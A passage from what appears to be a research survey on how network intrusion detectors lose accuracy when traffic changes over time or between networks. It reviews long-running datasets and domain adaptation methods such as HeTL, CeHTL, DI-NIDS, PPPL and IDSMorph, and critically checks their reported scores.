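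The attacks were the same before and after, so this is strong evidence that a change in normal traffic alone can seriously reduce a detector's performance. However, the program searched for traffic that would be hard to classify, and traffic in an ordinary office may be easier. The new flows also came from a different testbed, so measurement shift may explain part of the drop.

### Matching tests to causes

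Dividing the total loss among its causes would require changing the attacks, the normal traffic and the recording method one at a time between the same two networks, and no experiment so far has done this. Each cause can still be tested with a design that keeps the others fixed or nearly fixed.

| Cause | Design that tests it | Main evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack shift | Keep the normal traffic and the recording method, change the attacks | In the 1999 DARPA evaluation, detection averaged 72% for old attacks and 19% for new ones. Verkerken and colleagues found an average recall below 0.6 on each of three recent exploits. Cantone and colleagues found that ten of 11 attacks looked different in the two Canadian datasets. | Most staged attacks use one tool with one configuration, and the difference between the Canadian datasets may partly come from the networks.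 |
| Benign shift | Keep the attacks, change the normal traffic | Anser and colleagues lowered macro-F1 by nearly 30 points with new normal traffic alone. False positive rates rose in all eight transfers by Verkerken and colleagues. | The added traffic was deliberately difficult, and the eight transfers also changed the attacks and possibly the measurement. |
| Measurement shift and faults in the data | Keep the packets, repeat the flow extraction and labelling | Engelen and colleagues raised F1 on the botnet from 0.60 to 0.99. Campos's best F1 on new campaigns rose from 0.596 to 0.949. | Corrected data leaves out failed attacks, which may make the rest easier to detect, and correction did not improve transfer between the two networks. |

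## What long-running and operational traffic shows

Researchers launched nearly all the attacks in the tests described so far, usually with one tool in one configuration. Real attacks vary more, so traffic recorded in working networks or over many years better shows how attacks change. But the labels are less certain because researchers have no list of what the attackers did.

### How researchers collect and label real traffic

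A honeypot is a computer put on a network to be attacked. It has no users and starts no connections, so nearly everything that reaches it is unsolicited. The best-known long record, Kyoto 2006+, comes from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University and covers November 2006 to December 2015. Attacks make up 89.5% of it. The normal traffic comes from one extra machine, a mail and name server for a single domain, and the Kyoto team labelled everything on that machine as normal. The team labelled the honeypot traffic using an intrusion detection system, an antivirus product, a detector of exploit code, and the past behaviour of each address. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), whose *AnoShift* benchmark uses these records, warn that the normal traffic is not very diverse and that the labels may miss some attacks. Tada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017) later released a newer dataset from the same honeypots.

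A backbone capture records a link that carries traffic for many networks. The MAWILab archive holds daily 15-minute recordings of a link between Japan and the United States from 2007 to 2024. Four unsupervised detectors, each with three settings, search every recording for anomalies. A program groups alarms about the same traffic, and a statistical procedure accepts or rejects each group. Accepted groups get the label "anomalous", and rejected ones get "suspicious" or "notice". Traffic without an alarm counts as benign.

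Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025), in *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, converted parts of this archive into flow records and counted all three labels as attacks, including two that mark groups the procedure had rejected. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 72% of flows were labeled as attacks in the sample from January 2011, 56% in 2016 and 74% in 2021. The true share of malicious flows was probably lower, since a very large file transfer can also be an anomaly. The labels may also depend on the date, because unsupervised detectors look for departures from the surrounding traffic. The same flow could count as an attack in 2011 and as benign in 2021.

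Many companies send their employees' web requests through a proxy server, which logs each one. Bartos, Sofka and Franc (2016), in *Optimized Invariant Representation of Network Traffic for Detecting Unseen Malware Variants*, used such logs from 80 international companies, recorded between January and July 2015. Their malicious training examples came from public feeds and blacklists, and security experts analysed the results on the test data by hand. On the blog of Talos, Cisco's security research group, Bartos, Franc and Sofka explain that malicious domains are easy to collect from blocklists, security reports and sandboxes, while enough labelled traffic is hard to get. All traffic that nobody had identified as malicious counted as legitimate, so recall on such data covers only the malware that somebody found.

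### Change over time and change between networks

A detector trained on a network's 2010 traffic and run on the same network in 2015 will meet new attacks, and researchers often use this test as a stand-in for a move to another network. But benign shift and measurement shift are often smaller within one network than after a move, because the recording equipment and many of the users may stay the same. The operator can also collect new labels over time.

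In other respects, traffic changes more over time than between networks. Software and protocols change over ten years, but two networks on the same day largely share them. The two networks may also share attackers, since a botnet that scans the whole internet will reach both within days. A test over time can therefore overstate or understate how much performance a detector loses when it is moved to a new network.

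Stratosphere Laboratory, the Czech group behind the CTU-13 dataset, publishes a collection called Hornet, which holds forty days of traffic from eight identical honeypots in eight cities. Only location varies by design. Because honeypots have no users, the collection can be used to compare attacks across locations but not normal traffic.

### Ten years at the Kyoto honeypots

Dragoi and colleagues trained detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on three periods: other records from the same years, 2011 to 2013, and 2014 to 2015. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the years in each period. They sorted durations and byte counts into bins to suit one of their models, a small language model. The rows marked "unbinned" come from a separate test with the original numbers.

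| Detector | Trained on | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Normal records | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Isolation forest, unbinned | Normal records | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.328 |
| Autoencoder | Normal records | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder, unbinned | Normal records | 0.896 | 0.868 | 0.308 |
| Deep SVDD (a neural one-class method) | Normal records | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
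| Random forest | Both classes | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.462 |
| XGBoost | Both classes | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.387 |

The supervised detectors, and the isolation forest when given the original numbers, barely declined in the first three years after training. Much of the early loss in the binned rows therefore comes from data preparation, not the passage of time.

On 2014 traffic, every detector in the table had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning it tended to score normal traffic higher than attacks. The time gap between training and test data does not predict the drop in performance well either. The language model, tested on the full data for each year, had an AUROC of 0.87 in 2013, 0.24 in 2014 and 0.39 in 2015. Adding more recent training data lowered its AUROC on 2015 from 0.49, after training on 2006 and 2007, to 0.34, after training on all five years.

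Dragoi and colleagues trace the collapse partly to DNS traffic, which rose from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. They also measured distances between classes across years and found that normal traffic from 2014 and 2015 was far from the normal traffic in the training data, while attacks from those years were close to it. Both normal traffic and attacks had changed, so this is not a case of attack shift alone.

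Some of the new DNS traffic must have been in the attack class. Attacks make up about 86% of the 2014 test data, so normal traffic can account for at most 14 of the 37 percentage points. The machine that supplied the normal traffic was a name server, so a detector trained on its traffic would probably accept DNS requests as harmless. If so, the attackers happened to move to a kind of traffic that the detectors had learned to classify as normal. The normal traffic also had little variety, which probably made the collapse worse than it would be in an office network.

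### A backbone link in 2011 and 2021

Schraven and colleagues found that detection on the trans-Pacific link was much worse when the training traffic was ten years old. A random forest trained and tested on traffic from January 2021 had an AUROC of 0.90, but one trained on traffic from January 2011 reached only 0.61 on the 2021 traffic. The AUROC of a neural network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79.

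The loss did not grow steadily with age here either. A random forest trained on 2016 traffic seems to have reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on the 2021 traffic, worse than the one trained on 2011. The text gives 2021 as the training year for that figure, evidently by mistake. The share of flows labelled as attacks was also lowest in 2016, so the labels may have changed as much as the traffic. Feature scaling is another possible cause. Schraven and colleagues scaled each feature using its smallest and largest values. If they did this separately for each year, one extreme flow could change the scaled values of all the others, and a decision tree's cut-off points would no longer fit.

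Even with no time gap between training and test data, the random forest would be of little use to an operator. Trained on 2021 data, it caught 90% of the flows labelled as attacks in that month, but it also flagged about a third of those labelled benign. Some of these flagged flows may be mislabelled attacks, so the true false-alarm rate can't be known.

### New malware in the web traffic of 80 companies

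Bartos and colleagues looked for features that stay the same when malware authors make changes. In terms of the mixture model, they wanted a transformation of the data that would make the attack distribution A about the same in training and in use, even if the raw traffic differs.

Their detector classifies groups of flows, which they call bags. A bag contains all the requests from one user to one website, with a minimum of five. The detector starts from 115 features of each request, such as the length of the web address, the proportion of digits in it and the number of bytes sent, and transforms them in three steps:

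1. It rescales each feature within the bag to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying every value by the same factor then changes nothing.
2. It calculates the difference between every pair of requests for each feature. Adding the same amount to every value leaves these differences unchanged.
3. It turns both the rescaled values and the differences into histograms, which record the share of values in each range. The order and number of requests then no longer matter.

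Two versions of Sality, a family of Windows malware, show the effect. The first version's bag has web addresses of 45, 47, 45, 47 and 45 characters, and the second's has addresses of 55, 55, 55, 53 and 53. A detector that relies on raw length would represent the bags differently. In both bags, however, four of the ten pairs of addresses have equal lengths and six differ by two characters, so the histograms of differences are identical. The histograms of rescaled values still differ, because the first version mostly used its shorter length and the second mostly used its longer one.

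The width of the histogram ranges affects the result, so the detector learns it from the training data. It starts with 256 narrow ranges per histogram and gives each a weight. Training penalises differences between neighbouring weights, and the detector then merges neighbouring ranges whose weights have the same sign. This left about 13 ranges per histogram, and a linear support vector machine learned the final boundary from them.

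An attacker can change the server, the file name, the number of parameters in the address or the number of requests without much effect on this representation. Bartos and colleagues also list changes that would defeat it. Malware that sends identical requests has no variation to measure, and they removed 10% of flows for this reason. Encryption hides most of the features, which come from the address. In 2015 most malware used unencrypted connections, but most web traffic is now encrypted, so a similar detector would need a proxy to decrypt it.

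The training data contained 5,011 malicious bags from eight malware families and 26,825 legitimate ones. The test data contained 2,090 malicious bags from other families and 240,549 legitimate ones. On the test data, the detector had a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. A widely used signature-based security device caught 2% of the same malicious bags. A support vector machine that classified single flows by their raw features also did much worse than the full method.

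These figures mean the detector caught about 1,400 malicious bags and raised about 160 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.06%. (The abstract mentions 2,090 detected samples, but that is the total number of malicious bags in the test.) No other result in this literature combines such high recall on new malware families with so few false alarms on real company traffic. But if malicious bags were ten times rarer, precision would be 47% at the same recall and false positive rate.

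The test resembles a held-out attack test more than a move to a new network. Bartos and colleagues pooled traffic from all 80 companies and do not report a test on a company absent from the training data. The 90% and 67% figures also come from one point on the precision-recall curve for the test data, but an operator must choose a threshold before the new malware arrives.

### Updating a detector as the traffic changes

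Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, attribute falling detector performance to drift in network traffic and to the imbalance between common and rare classes. Owners can update a detector when its performance falls, but labeling new traffic is expensive, so several recent systems try to decide when an update is necessary and which few flows to label.

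Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, designed such a system for anomaly detectors. They argue that these detectors are immune to changes in attacks but perform worse when normal behaviour changes. The Kyoto results are a counterexample to the claim of immunity. Their system first adjusts the detector's scores so that they can be used as probabilities, then tests statistically whether scores on new and old traffic follow the same distribution. If they don't, an optimisation procedure finds the smallest set of new samples that accounts for the difference, and a person labels only those. The update then limits how much the model parameters that matter most for the old traffic can change, so that the detector does not forget that traffic.

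A framework published in 2025 follows the same cycle without people labelling the new traffic. Its detector is an autoencoder trained on labelled traffic to place normal flows close together and attacks far from them. The framework labels new traffic with whichever half of the autoencoder, the compressing half or the rebuilding half, separates normal flows from attacks more clearly overall.

To limit forgetting, the framework keeps a frozen copy of the old model. As the new model trains on the selected flows, the framework penalizes it when its pattern of similarities between flows differs from the old model's. The main weakness is that the labels come from the same detector that needs updating. If a new attack looks like old normal traffic, the detector will label it as normal and then train on that wrong label.

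On the Kyoto data, the framework was trained on data from 2007 and updated once, with data from 2011. Its F1 was then 0.963 on 2011, 0.954 on 2012 and 0.961 on 2013, slightly ahead of three other systems in each year. On 2014, all four systems had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 and an MCC near 0, which is no better than guessing. This failure would not be obvious from F1, because flagging everything in that year's test data gives an F1 of 0.92.

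The framework's best-known result, a gain of up to 11.72% in F1, is its margin over the system of Han and colleagues after both had updated. The update itself added only 1.43% to the framework's F1, which was 0.418 beforehand. Attacks made up 30.5% of the test data, so flagging every flow would have given an F1 of 0.467. The result comes from two staged Canadian datasets, CIC-IDS2017 for training and CICDDoS2019 for updating and testing, each covering only a few days.

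That test has other faults. The 2019 data contained few normal flows, so the researchers generated 98% of the normal flows they used from about 25,000 real ones. They also gave the detector encoded addresses and timestamps, which can lead it to learn shortcuts. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together worked much better, with an MCC of 0.42 against little more than 0.1 for the framework.

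How much an update helps depends on how much normal traffic has changed. Another recent system updates autoencoders with labels for 1% of incoming samples. It raised F1 by 4% on CIC-IDS2017, where normal traffic changes little, and by 73% on the Kitsune dataset, where it changes a lot.

### Detectors in daily use

Published measurements from working deployments are rare. Bartos and colleagues' detector ran on company networks and sent its findings to an operator's console, but they report no figures on how operators used the alerts. Han and colleagues report better adaptation with far fewer labels in an initial deployment at an electric power control system, but they used system logs rather than network flows.

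*Beyond the Syntax* (2026) asked security experts to judge detection rules that a language model wrote for signature-based systems, rather than for learned detectors. It found critical gaps between syntactically valid rules and rules fit for use. A 2026 thesis, *Mitigating Distribution Shift and Label Noise*, names changing traffic and errors in automatic labels as two main obstacles to deploying neural network detectors. These problems also make the long-running datasets hard to interpret.

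Evidence on attacks by AI systems is even thinner. A 2025 survey of language models, *Network Intrusion Detection*, cites a system that used a language model to rewrite malicious traffic and evaded six deep learning detectors in more than 40% of attempts. That experiment used existing datasets and traffic written specifically to deceive detectors, so it does not measure the recall of a learned detector against AI-driven attackers on a real network.

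## Experiments that adapt a detector to the target network

Methods for adapting a detector differ mainly in what data they need from the target network. A few need none, many need a sample of unlabelled traffic, and the rest need some labelled flows. Unlabelled traffic is easy to get because a NIDS already receives it. Labelling takes analysts' time, and they can only label attacks they have noticed.

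### Preparing a detector without target data

Without target data, a developer can only make the detector less sensitive to changes that are likely to occur. Bartos and colleagues tried to do this with histograms built from web requests. *IDSMorph* applies the idea to packets. Its neural network trains on one day of unlabelled backbone traffic, about 8.1 million flows, and uses only the size, timing and direction of each packet. For each flow, the training program makes four altered copies: one with some packets masked, one with packets shuffled locally, one with packets missing and one with packets repeated. The neural network learns to turn a flow and its copies into nearly the same embedding, a short list of numbers that represents the flow. Congestion or packet loss in a new network should change the embedding very little.

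These embeddings raised the F1 of other detectors by 3.7 to 4.8 points for supervised methods and by 3.3 to 6.2 points for unsupervised ones. These gains are small compared with the average loss of 55 points that the same paper reports for existing detectors moved to another dataset.

### A common space for old and new attacks

HeTL (2017) and its successor CeHTL (2019) use unlabelled target traffic. Both assume that most new attacks are variants of known ones and share traits with them that are hard to see in the raw features. HeTL therefore combines the raw features into a small set in which source and target flows lie close together, then trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled source flows using those combined features.

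Let the rows of a matrix S be the source flows and the rows of T the target flows. HeTL looks for compressed versions of both, V_S and V_T, with only k numbers per flow, and for two matrices, P_S and P_T, that turn the compressed flows back into the original features. It minimises

‖S − V_S P_S‖² + ‖T − V_T P_T‖² + β ‖V_S − V_T‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The two reconstruction errors keep the compressed flows faithful to the originals. The last term pulls the two networks together, and β sets how much that matters. The algorithm holds three of the four unknown matrices fixed, improves the other one, and repeats this in turn until the total stops falling. Because S and T have separate P matrices, the two datasets do not need the same features.

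The last term compares flows row by row, so the order of the rows matters. If row 7 of S is a flood and row 7 of T is a web request, HeTL pulls the web request towards the flood. Without labels, the target rows can't be sorted by class, so CeHTL approximates the sorting by splitting the target flows into two clusters and comparing each cluster with the source's normal and attack flows. It lines up the groups that match best, then minimises the same total.

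The researchers tested HeTL and CeHTL on NSL-KDD. They trained on normal records plus one attack family and tested on normal records plus another, with equal numbers of normal and attack records. The three main tasks went from denial of service to probes, from denial of service to remote break-ins, and from probes to remote break-ins. Ordinary classifiers (a decision tree, a linear support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method) had an accuracy of 0.47 to 0.74 and an F1 of 0.1 to 0.65, which is below the F1 of 0.67 that flagging every record as an attack would have given. HeTL and CeHTL exceeded 0.70 in accuracy and 0.75 in F1, and CeHTL's best result averaged 0.88 on both measures over ten runs.

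CeHTL ranked flows better than HeTL in two of the three main tasks. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, its AUROC was 0.93 when trained on denial of service and tested on probes, and 0.91 when trained on probes and tested on remote break-ins, compared with 0.82 and 0.65 for HeTL. The researchers say denial of service resembles probes more than it resembles remote break-ins, which makes the groups easier to match. In eleven further tasks, they trained on one specific attack type and tested on another. Adaptation beat the ordinary classifiers in all 14 tasks, but accuracy reached 0.8 to 0.9 in only five.

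The comparison favours the adapted methods because they process the unlabelled target records, including the new attacks, before classifying them. An operator could do the same only with traffic that already contains the new attack. The normal records in the source and target data also came from the same dataset, so the experiments test detection of held-out attacks and provide little evidence about changes in normal traffic.

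The researchers also varied the share of attacks. Every method had a lower F1 at 10% attacks. The F1 of HeTL and CeHTL rose by half when the share went from 10% to 20%, and kept rising after that. Some of this is because F1 depends on the share of attacks even when a detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A detector with a recall of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.12 has an F1 of 0.88 on balanced data, 0.59 at 10% attacks and 0.01 at one attack in a thousand flows.

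Clustering is also likely to fail when attacks are rare. CeHTL relies on the target flows splitting into a normal group and an attack group. With one attack in a thousand flows, the two most distinct groups would probably both be normal, such as short web requests and long backups, and CeHTL would match one of them to the source attacks.

*Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar method to transfer a detector between a gas pipeline system and a water storage tank. It groups flows with K-medoids, which is less sensitive to outliers because the centre of each cluster is a real flow. It then matches each target cluster to the most similar source cluster and learns features that bring the matched flows together. Both the control system and the attack differed between source and target in every test. NMRI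 and SMRI are two kinds of false sensor reading, and MPCI is a malicious change to a controller's settings.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1, adapted | F1, best of five unadapted | Accuracy, adapted | Accuracy, best of five unadapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, gas | NMRI, water | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| SMRI, gas | MPCI, water | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Denial of service, water | NMRI, gas | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
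| SMRI, water | MPCI, gas | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Adaptation raised F1 by 32 to 45 points. This test was harder than the one on NSL-KDD because the normal traffic changed too. But each pair of accuracy and F1 scores is possible only if attacks made up at least a third of the test flows. Wang compared the method only with classifiers without adaptation, so the results do not show whether it improves on CeHTL.

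### Adversarial domain adaptation

Adversarial domain adaptation uses neural networks instead of the linear projections in HeTL and CeHTL, and it replaces the row-by-row comparison with a classifier trained to distinguish source flows from target flows. As Li and colleagues describe it, a feature extractor G turns a flow x into a short list of numbers, G(x). From that list, a label classifier C estimates the probability that the flow is an attack, and a domain discriminator D estimates the probability that it came from the source network.

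Training repeats three steps:

1. The label classifier learns from labelled source flows. It minimises L_C = −E_attack[log C(G(x))] − E_normal[log(1 − C(G(x)))], where E is an average over the flows named beside it.
2. The discriminator learns from source and target flows. It needs to know only which network each came from, and it minimises L_D = −E_source[log D(G(x))] − E_target[log(1 − D(G(x)))].
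3. The extractor adjusts its features to keep L_C low while making target flows look like source flows to the discriminator. For the second aim it minimises L_G = −E_target[log D(G(x))].

If the discriminator gives a target flow a 10% probability of coming from the source, that flow contributes −log 0.1, or 2.30, to L_G. The contribution falls to 0.69 if the extractor changes the features until that probability is 50%. When the discriminator can only guess, D is 0.5 for every flow and L_D is 1.39. In the Ben-David bound, training has then made d small but has done nothing to reduce λ.

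Layeghy, Baktashmotlagh and Portmann (*DI-NIDS*, 2022) tested a common variant, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which combines the steps using a layer that reverses the sign of the discriminator's correction before it reaches the extractor. They argue that such methods work poorly on intrusion data because attacks are rare. Their own system, DI-NIDS, keeps the trained extractor, which reduces 43 NetFlow features to ten, and replaces the label classifier with a one-class SVM. The table gives F1 in percent, and its last row shows the score for flagging every flow as an attack.

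| Detector | Target data used | CIC-2018 to UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15 to CIC-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | None | 3.1 | 30.8 |
| DANN | Unlabelled flows | 17.3 | 61.9 |
| One-class SVM | None | 86.2 | 15.7 |
| DI-NIDS | Unlabelled flows | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| Flags everything | None | 7.6 | 21.4 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the feed-forward network's F1 in one direction and raised it more than fivefold in the other, but only to 17.3%. DI-NIDS was the only detector that did well in both directions. On average, it scored 6.4 points lower than on the source network. Layeghy and colleagues compare this with the 19.3 points that EFC lost in tests by Pontes and colleagues, but those tests used different datasets.

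The scores of the one-class SVM and DI-NIDS are hard to reconcile with other evidence. If F1 measures attack detection, as it does for the feed-forward network, a detector could score 86% on UNSW-NB15 only by flagging less than 1.5% of normal flows in a network it was not trained on. In the tests by Verkerken and colleagues, a transferred one-class SVM flagged 73% or more of normal flows.

The F1 scores would make more sense if they measured how well the detector recognises normal flows. A detector that never raised an alert would then score 93.6% on the 2018 data and 98.0% on UNSW-NB15. When trained and tested on the same network, the one-class SVM scored 93.0% and 98.3%, and DI-NIDS scored 93.2% and 98.7%. The 93.3% after the move to the 2018 data could then come from a detector that misses every attack. Recall and the false positive rate would show whether it does, but the paper gives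 only F1.

### When alignment matches the wrong flows

The discriminator's loss depends only on which network each flow came from, so alignment can leave the discriminator unable to tell the two networks apart while still placing attacks from one among normal flows from the other.

Adaptation can cause false alarms when the target sample contains no attacks. Suppose the source sample has 500 normal flows and 500 attacks, and the operator adapts the detector during a quiet week with 1,000 normal flows. To keep the discriminator from telling source and target flows apart, the extractor has to give both the same distribution in feature space, which puts half of the target flows where the source attacks lie. A label classifier that is perfect on the source would then flag 500 of the 1,000 normal flows as attacks.

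The same problem arises whenever the share of attacks differs between the two networks. If the aligned features have the same distribution in both networks, any detector that uses them flags the same share q of the flows in both. Its error in each network is at least the difference between q and the share of attacks there. The two errors therefore add up to at least |p_S − p_T|, where p_S and p_T are the shares of attacks in the source and target networks.

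The share of attacks differs enough between public datasets for this to matter. *Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks with Domain-Adaptive Multi-Modal Learning* (2025) builds 20 cross-network datasets from four collections, in which that share ranges from 15.5% (ANDMAL2017, Android malware) to 79.7% (its version of CIC-IDS2017). With CIC-IDS2017 as the source and ANDMAL2017 as the target, a detector with no errors on the source would flag 79.7% of the target flows after perfect alignment, including at least 76% of the normal ones. In the other direction, it would catch at most 19% of attacks.

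The two networks in the DI-NIDS tests differ less in their share of attacks (4% and 12%), but perfect alignment would still limit F1 to 50% for a detector that made no errors on the source. The DANN's F1 of 61.9% is above that limit, so its alignment was probably incomplete, which may have helped.

A new attack family can end up among normal flows even when both networks have the same share of attacks. In an invented example, each network has 900 normal flows and 100 attacks. The source attacks are floods, and the target attacks are botnet check-ins that look much like software updates. For the distributions to match, 100 target flows have to move to the region of the floods. The table compares two ways of doing this.

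| Target flows placed with the floods | Target flows placed with normal traffic | Recall | False positive rate | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 botnet check-ins | 900 normal flows | 1.00 | 0.00 | Can only guess |
| 100 rapid page loads | 800 other normal flows and 100 botnet check-ins | 0.00 | 0.11 | Can only guess |

Nothing in the unlabelled data favours the correct match. The extractor will tend towards the match that distorts the features less, and rapid page loads resemble a flood more than botnet check-ins do.

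HeTL avoids part of this trouble in its tests by giving the source and target the same balance of classes. Training on attacks from other networks, as XeNIDS does, requires no alignment, but the detector can learn shortcuts.

### Pseudo-labels and a known share of attacks

Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *General Domain Adaptation Through Proportional Progressive Pseudo Labeling*, attribute the poor results of earlier methods to wrong matches. Their method, PPPL, has no discriminator. It trains the detector on target data, using the detector's own predictions as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels.

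PPPL starts with a neural network trained on the source and then repeats the following steps 45 times:

1. The network scores every target sample, and its higher-scoring class becomes the pseudo-label.
2. PPPL measures certainty as the gap between the two scores. In the first round it keeps only about the most certain tenth of each class, and it keeps a little more in each round until it includes everything.
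3. If a class has a larger share of the pseudo-labels than the operator expects, PPPL drops the least certain members of that class until the share is right.
4. The network trains on the remaining target samples, with less weight on the uncertain ones, and on a random selection of labelled source samples.

The order matters because a network that has trained on a wrong pseudo-label becomes more likely to give the same label to similar samples in the next round. In tests on images and product reviews, the same number of wrong labels did more damage when added in the first round than in the tenth.

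Hashemi and Keller treated three days of CIC-IDS2017 as separate domains and classified packets instead of flows. Tuesday has password guessing, Wednesday has denial of service and an exploit of the Heartbleed flaw, and Thursday has web attacks and infiltration. Malicious packets make up 2.2%, 18.2% and 2.7% of the packets on those days. The table gives F1 scores, with a calculated column for flagging every packet as malicious. CDAN is an adversarial method whose discriminator also uses the classifier's predictions, and CAN assigns pseudo-labels by clustering.

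| Trained on | Tested on | No adaptation | CDAN | CAN | PPPL | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Wednesday | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.662 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| Tuesday | Thursday | 0.215 | 0.004 | 0.169 | 0.708 | 0.053 |
| Wednesday | Tuesday | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.123 | 0.855 | 0.043 |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.712 | 0.053 |
| Thursday | Tuesday | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.784 | 0.043 |
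| Thursday | Wednesday | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.964 | 0.308 |
| Average | | 0.068 | 0.009 | 0.215 | 0.833 | 0.135 |

Adversarial adaptation did worse than no adaptation in five of the six tasks, but both did so poorly that the difference hardly matters. In four tasks CAN did better than the program that flags everything, but it caught almost nothing in the other two. PPPL averaged 0.833, far above all of them, even though every task included attack types missing from the labelled data.

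Hashemi and Keller gave PPPL the exact share of attacks in the target, which an operator would not know. They tested wrong shares on other data, including a collection of Yahoo time series, where F1 was 0.285 with the true share, 0.264 with a 10% error, and 0.081 without adaptation. But the share of anomalies differed little between the two parts of that collection. A guess based on Tuesday's traffic would be eight times too low for Wednesday, and they did not test an error that large on network traffic.

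The normal traffic on all three days came from the same simulated users, so moving the detector to a different real network would make the pseudo-labels less reliable. If the detector initially flags a hospital's image transfers with high certainty, PPPL will train on them as attacks in its first round. Hashemi (2021) later included the method in a dissertation as a way to detect unseen attacks while labelling a limited amount of data.

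A recent algorithm combines adversarial alignment with pseudo-labels and aligns class prototypes, which are typical points for each class. It reached an F1 of 89.7% when adapted from UNSW-NB15 to ToN-IoT and 84.1% from NSL-KDD to BoT-IoT. Flagging every flow as an attack would score an F1 of 78.0% on the NetFlow version of ToN-IoT and 99.8% on that of BoT-IoT. Unless the researchers rebalanced BoT-IoT, the algorithm did worse there than flagging every flow would.

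### Building the boundary from the target's own traffic

The neural networks in *IDSMorph* stay fixed after training, and the system determines what is normal from the target's unlabelled traffic. It relies on each service's traffic being regular. Across ten Google searches, the packet sizes of different visits had a correlation of about 0.99, while their contents had a correlation of only about 0.6.

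IDSMorph groups flows by service and clusters their embeddings within each time window. It treats the centre of the largest cluster as normal and flags flows that lie too far from it. It makes similar comparisons across related services on other servers, between the clients of one service, and between clients' behaviour over all services. A large deviation in any comparison raises an alert. It also takes earlier centres into account to smooth out temporary disturbances.

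The researchers trained each detector on one public dataset and tested it on the others. IDSMorph lost no more than one point of F1, while 16 existing detectors lost 55 points on average. IDSMorph built its boundary from the traffic it was judging, whereas the existing detectors used no data from the target in this test. Without the adjustable boundary, IDSMorph's F1 fell by 21 points.

In a month-long deployment at a research organisation, security staff attacked test machines at times they chose. IDSMorph detected all the attacks with a precision of 0.9999. Attacks made up less than 0.0005% of 2.27 billion traffic records, so this precision corresponds to about one false alarm in the month. By Axelsson's reasoning, a detector needs a false positive rate roughly this low to be useful when attacks are so rare.

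The figure depends on the attackers' own records, which list only the staged attacks. The paper acknowledges that these records do not prove the remaining traffic was benign. F1 also varied with the similarity threshold for grouping flows. It was 0.910 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.999 at 0.9 and 0.960 at 0.95. An operator without labelled attacks could not measure which value works best.

IDSMorph assumes that most flows in each group are normal. During a long flood, most flows to the victim's web server are attacks, so the largest cluster may be the flood. Comparison with related services can reveal this, unless attacks dominate their traffic too. Rarely used services are also a weak point, because IDSMorph skips a comparison until it has seen enough traffic to establish a centre.

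### Adding a few labelled flows

The simplest way to use target labels is fine-tuning, which means training a neural network on the source and then continuing its training on labelled target flows. Singla, Bertino and Verma (2019), in *Overcoming the Lack of Labeled Data*, found that a fine-tuned network identified new attacks much better than one trained from scratch when there was relatively little training data.

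*Preparing Network Intrusion Detection Deep Learning Models with Minimal Data* (Singla, Bertino and Verma, 2020) combines a small number of labelled target flows with adversarial adaptation. The labels make it possible to distinguish correct matches from wrong ones, which alignment without labels cannot do. According to DAIS's *Adversarial Domain Adaptation Learning for Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Based Military Solutions*, a summary from a defence research programme, the generator (which serves as the feature extractor) and the discriminator each have layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons.

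Singla and colleagues first split UNSW-NB15 into two parts with different attack families, so the source and target had the same features. They then moved from NSL-KDD to UNSW-NB15, which have different features and come from different networks. According to a summary by Layeghy and colleagues, the method was more accurate than fine-tuning on various attack classes, with the same number of labelled target samples. The split of UNSW-NB15 is the milder test because its attack families resemble each other.

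Labels from the target network do not always help. *IDSMorph* reports that existing detectors still lost more than 34 points of F1 after fine-tuning on 5% of the target data. For the NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15, 5% would be about 120,000 labelled flows. When the researchers varied the amount of target data, some detectors gained over 5.6 points where source and target shared attacks of the same category. Others lost 27.19 points where the shift between the datasets exceeded 27.85%, though the paper does not explain how it calculated this percentage. The paper attributes the losses to overfitting, in which the detectors learned the particular attacks in the labelled sample instead of what such attacks have in common.

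That explanation fits what Campos and Cantone and their colleagues found in staged datasets, where thousands of attack flows can be near-copies of each other. Labelling 5,000 flows from one flood gives little more information than labelling 50. The high false positive rates after fine-tuning suggest another cause, which is that more attack examples do not teach a detector what normal traffic looks like in the new network.

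Gupta and colleagues address the first difficulty by choosing which flows to label. Their framework uses the density of the data to select the most informative flows, then trains generative models to produce varied synthetic examples for the training set. This could make a small number of labels more useful, but the models can only produce variations of attacks in the labelled sample.

Labelling more flows does not guarantee a good result either. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026) proposes a detector for military networks of connected devices that adjusts through adapters, small trainable modules added to a pretrained model. Moved from ToN-IoT to UNSW-NB15, it reached 71.64% accuracy, the highest of the methods compared. The researchers had retrained the relevant models on 110,794 UNSW-NB15 flows, 63% of them attacks. On a test set with the same mix,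 flagging every flow as an attack would give 63% accuracy.

### Requirements and gains compared

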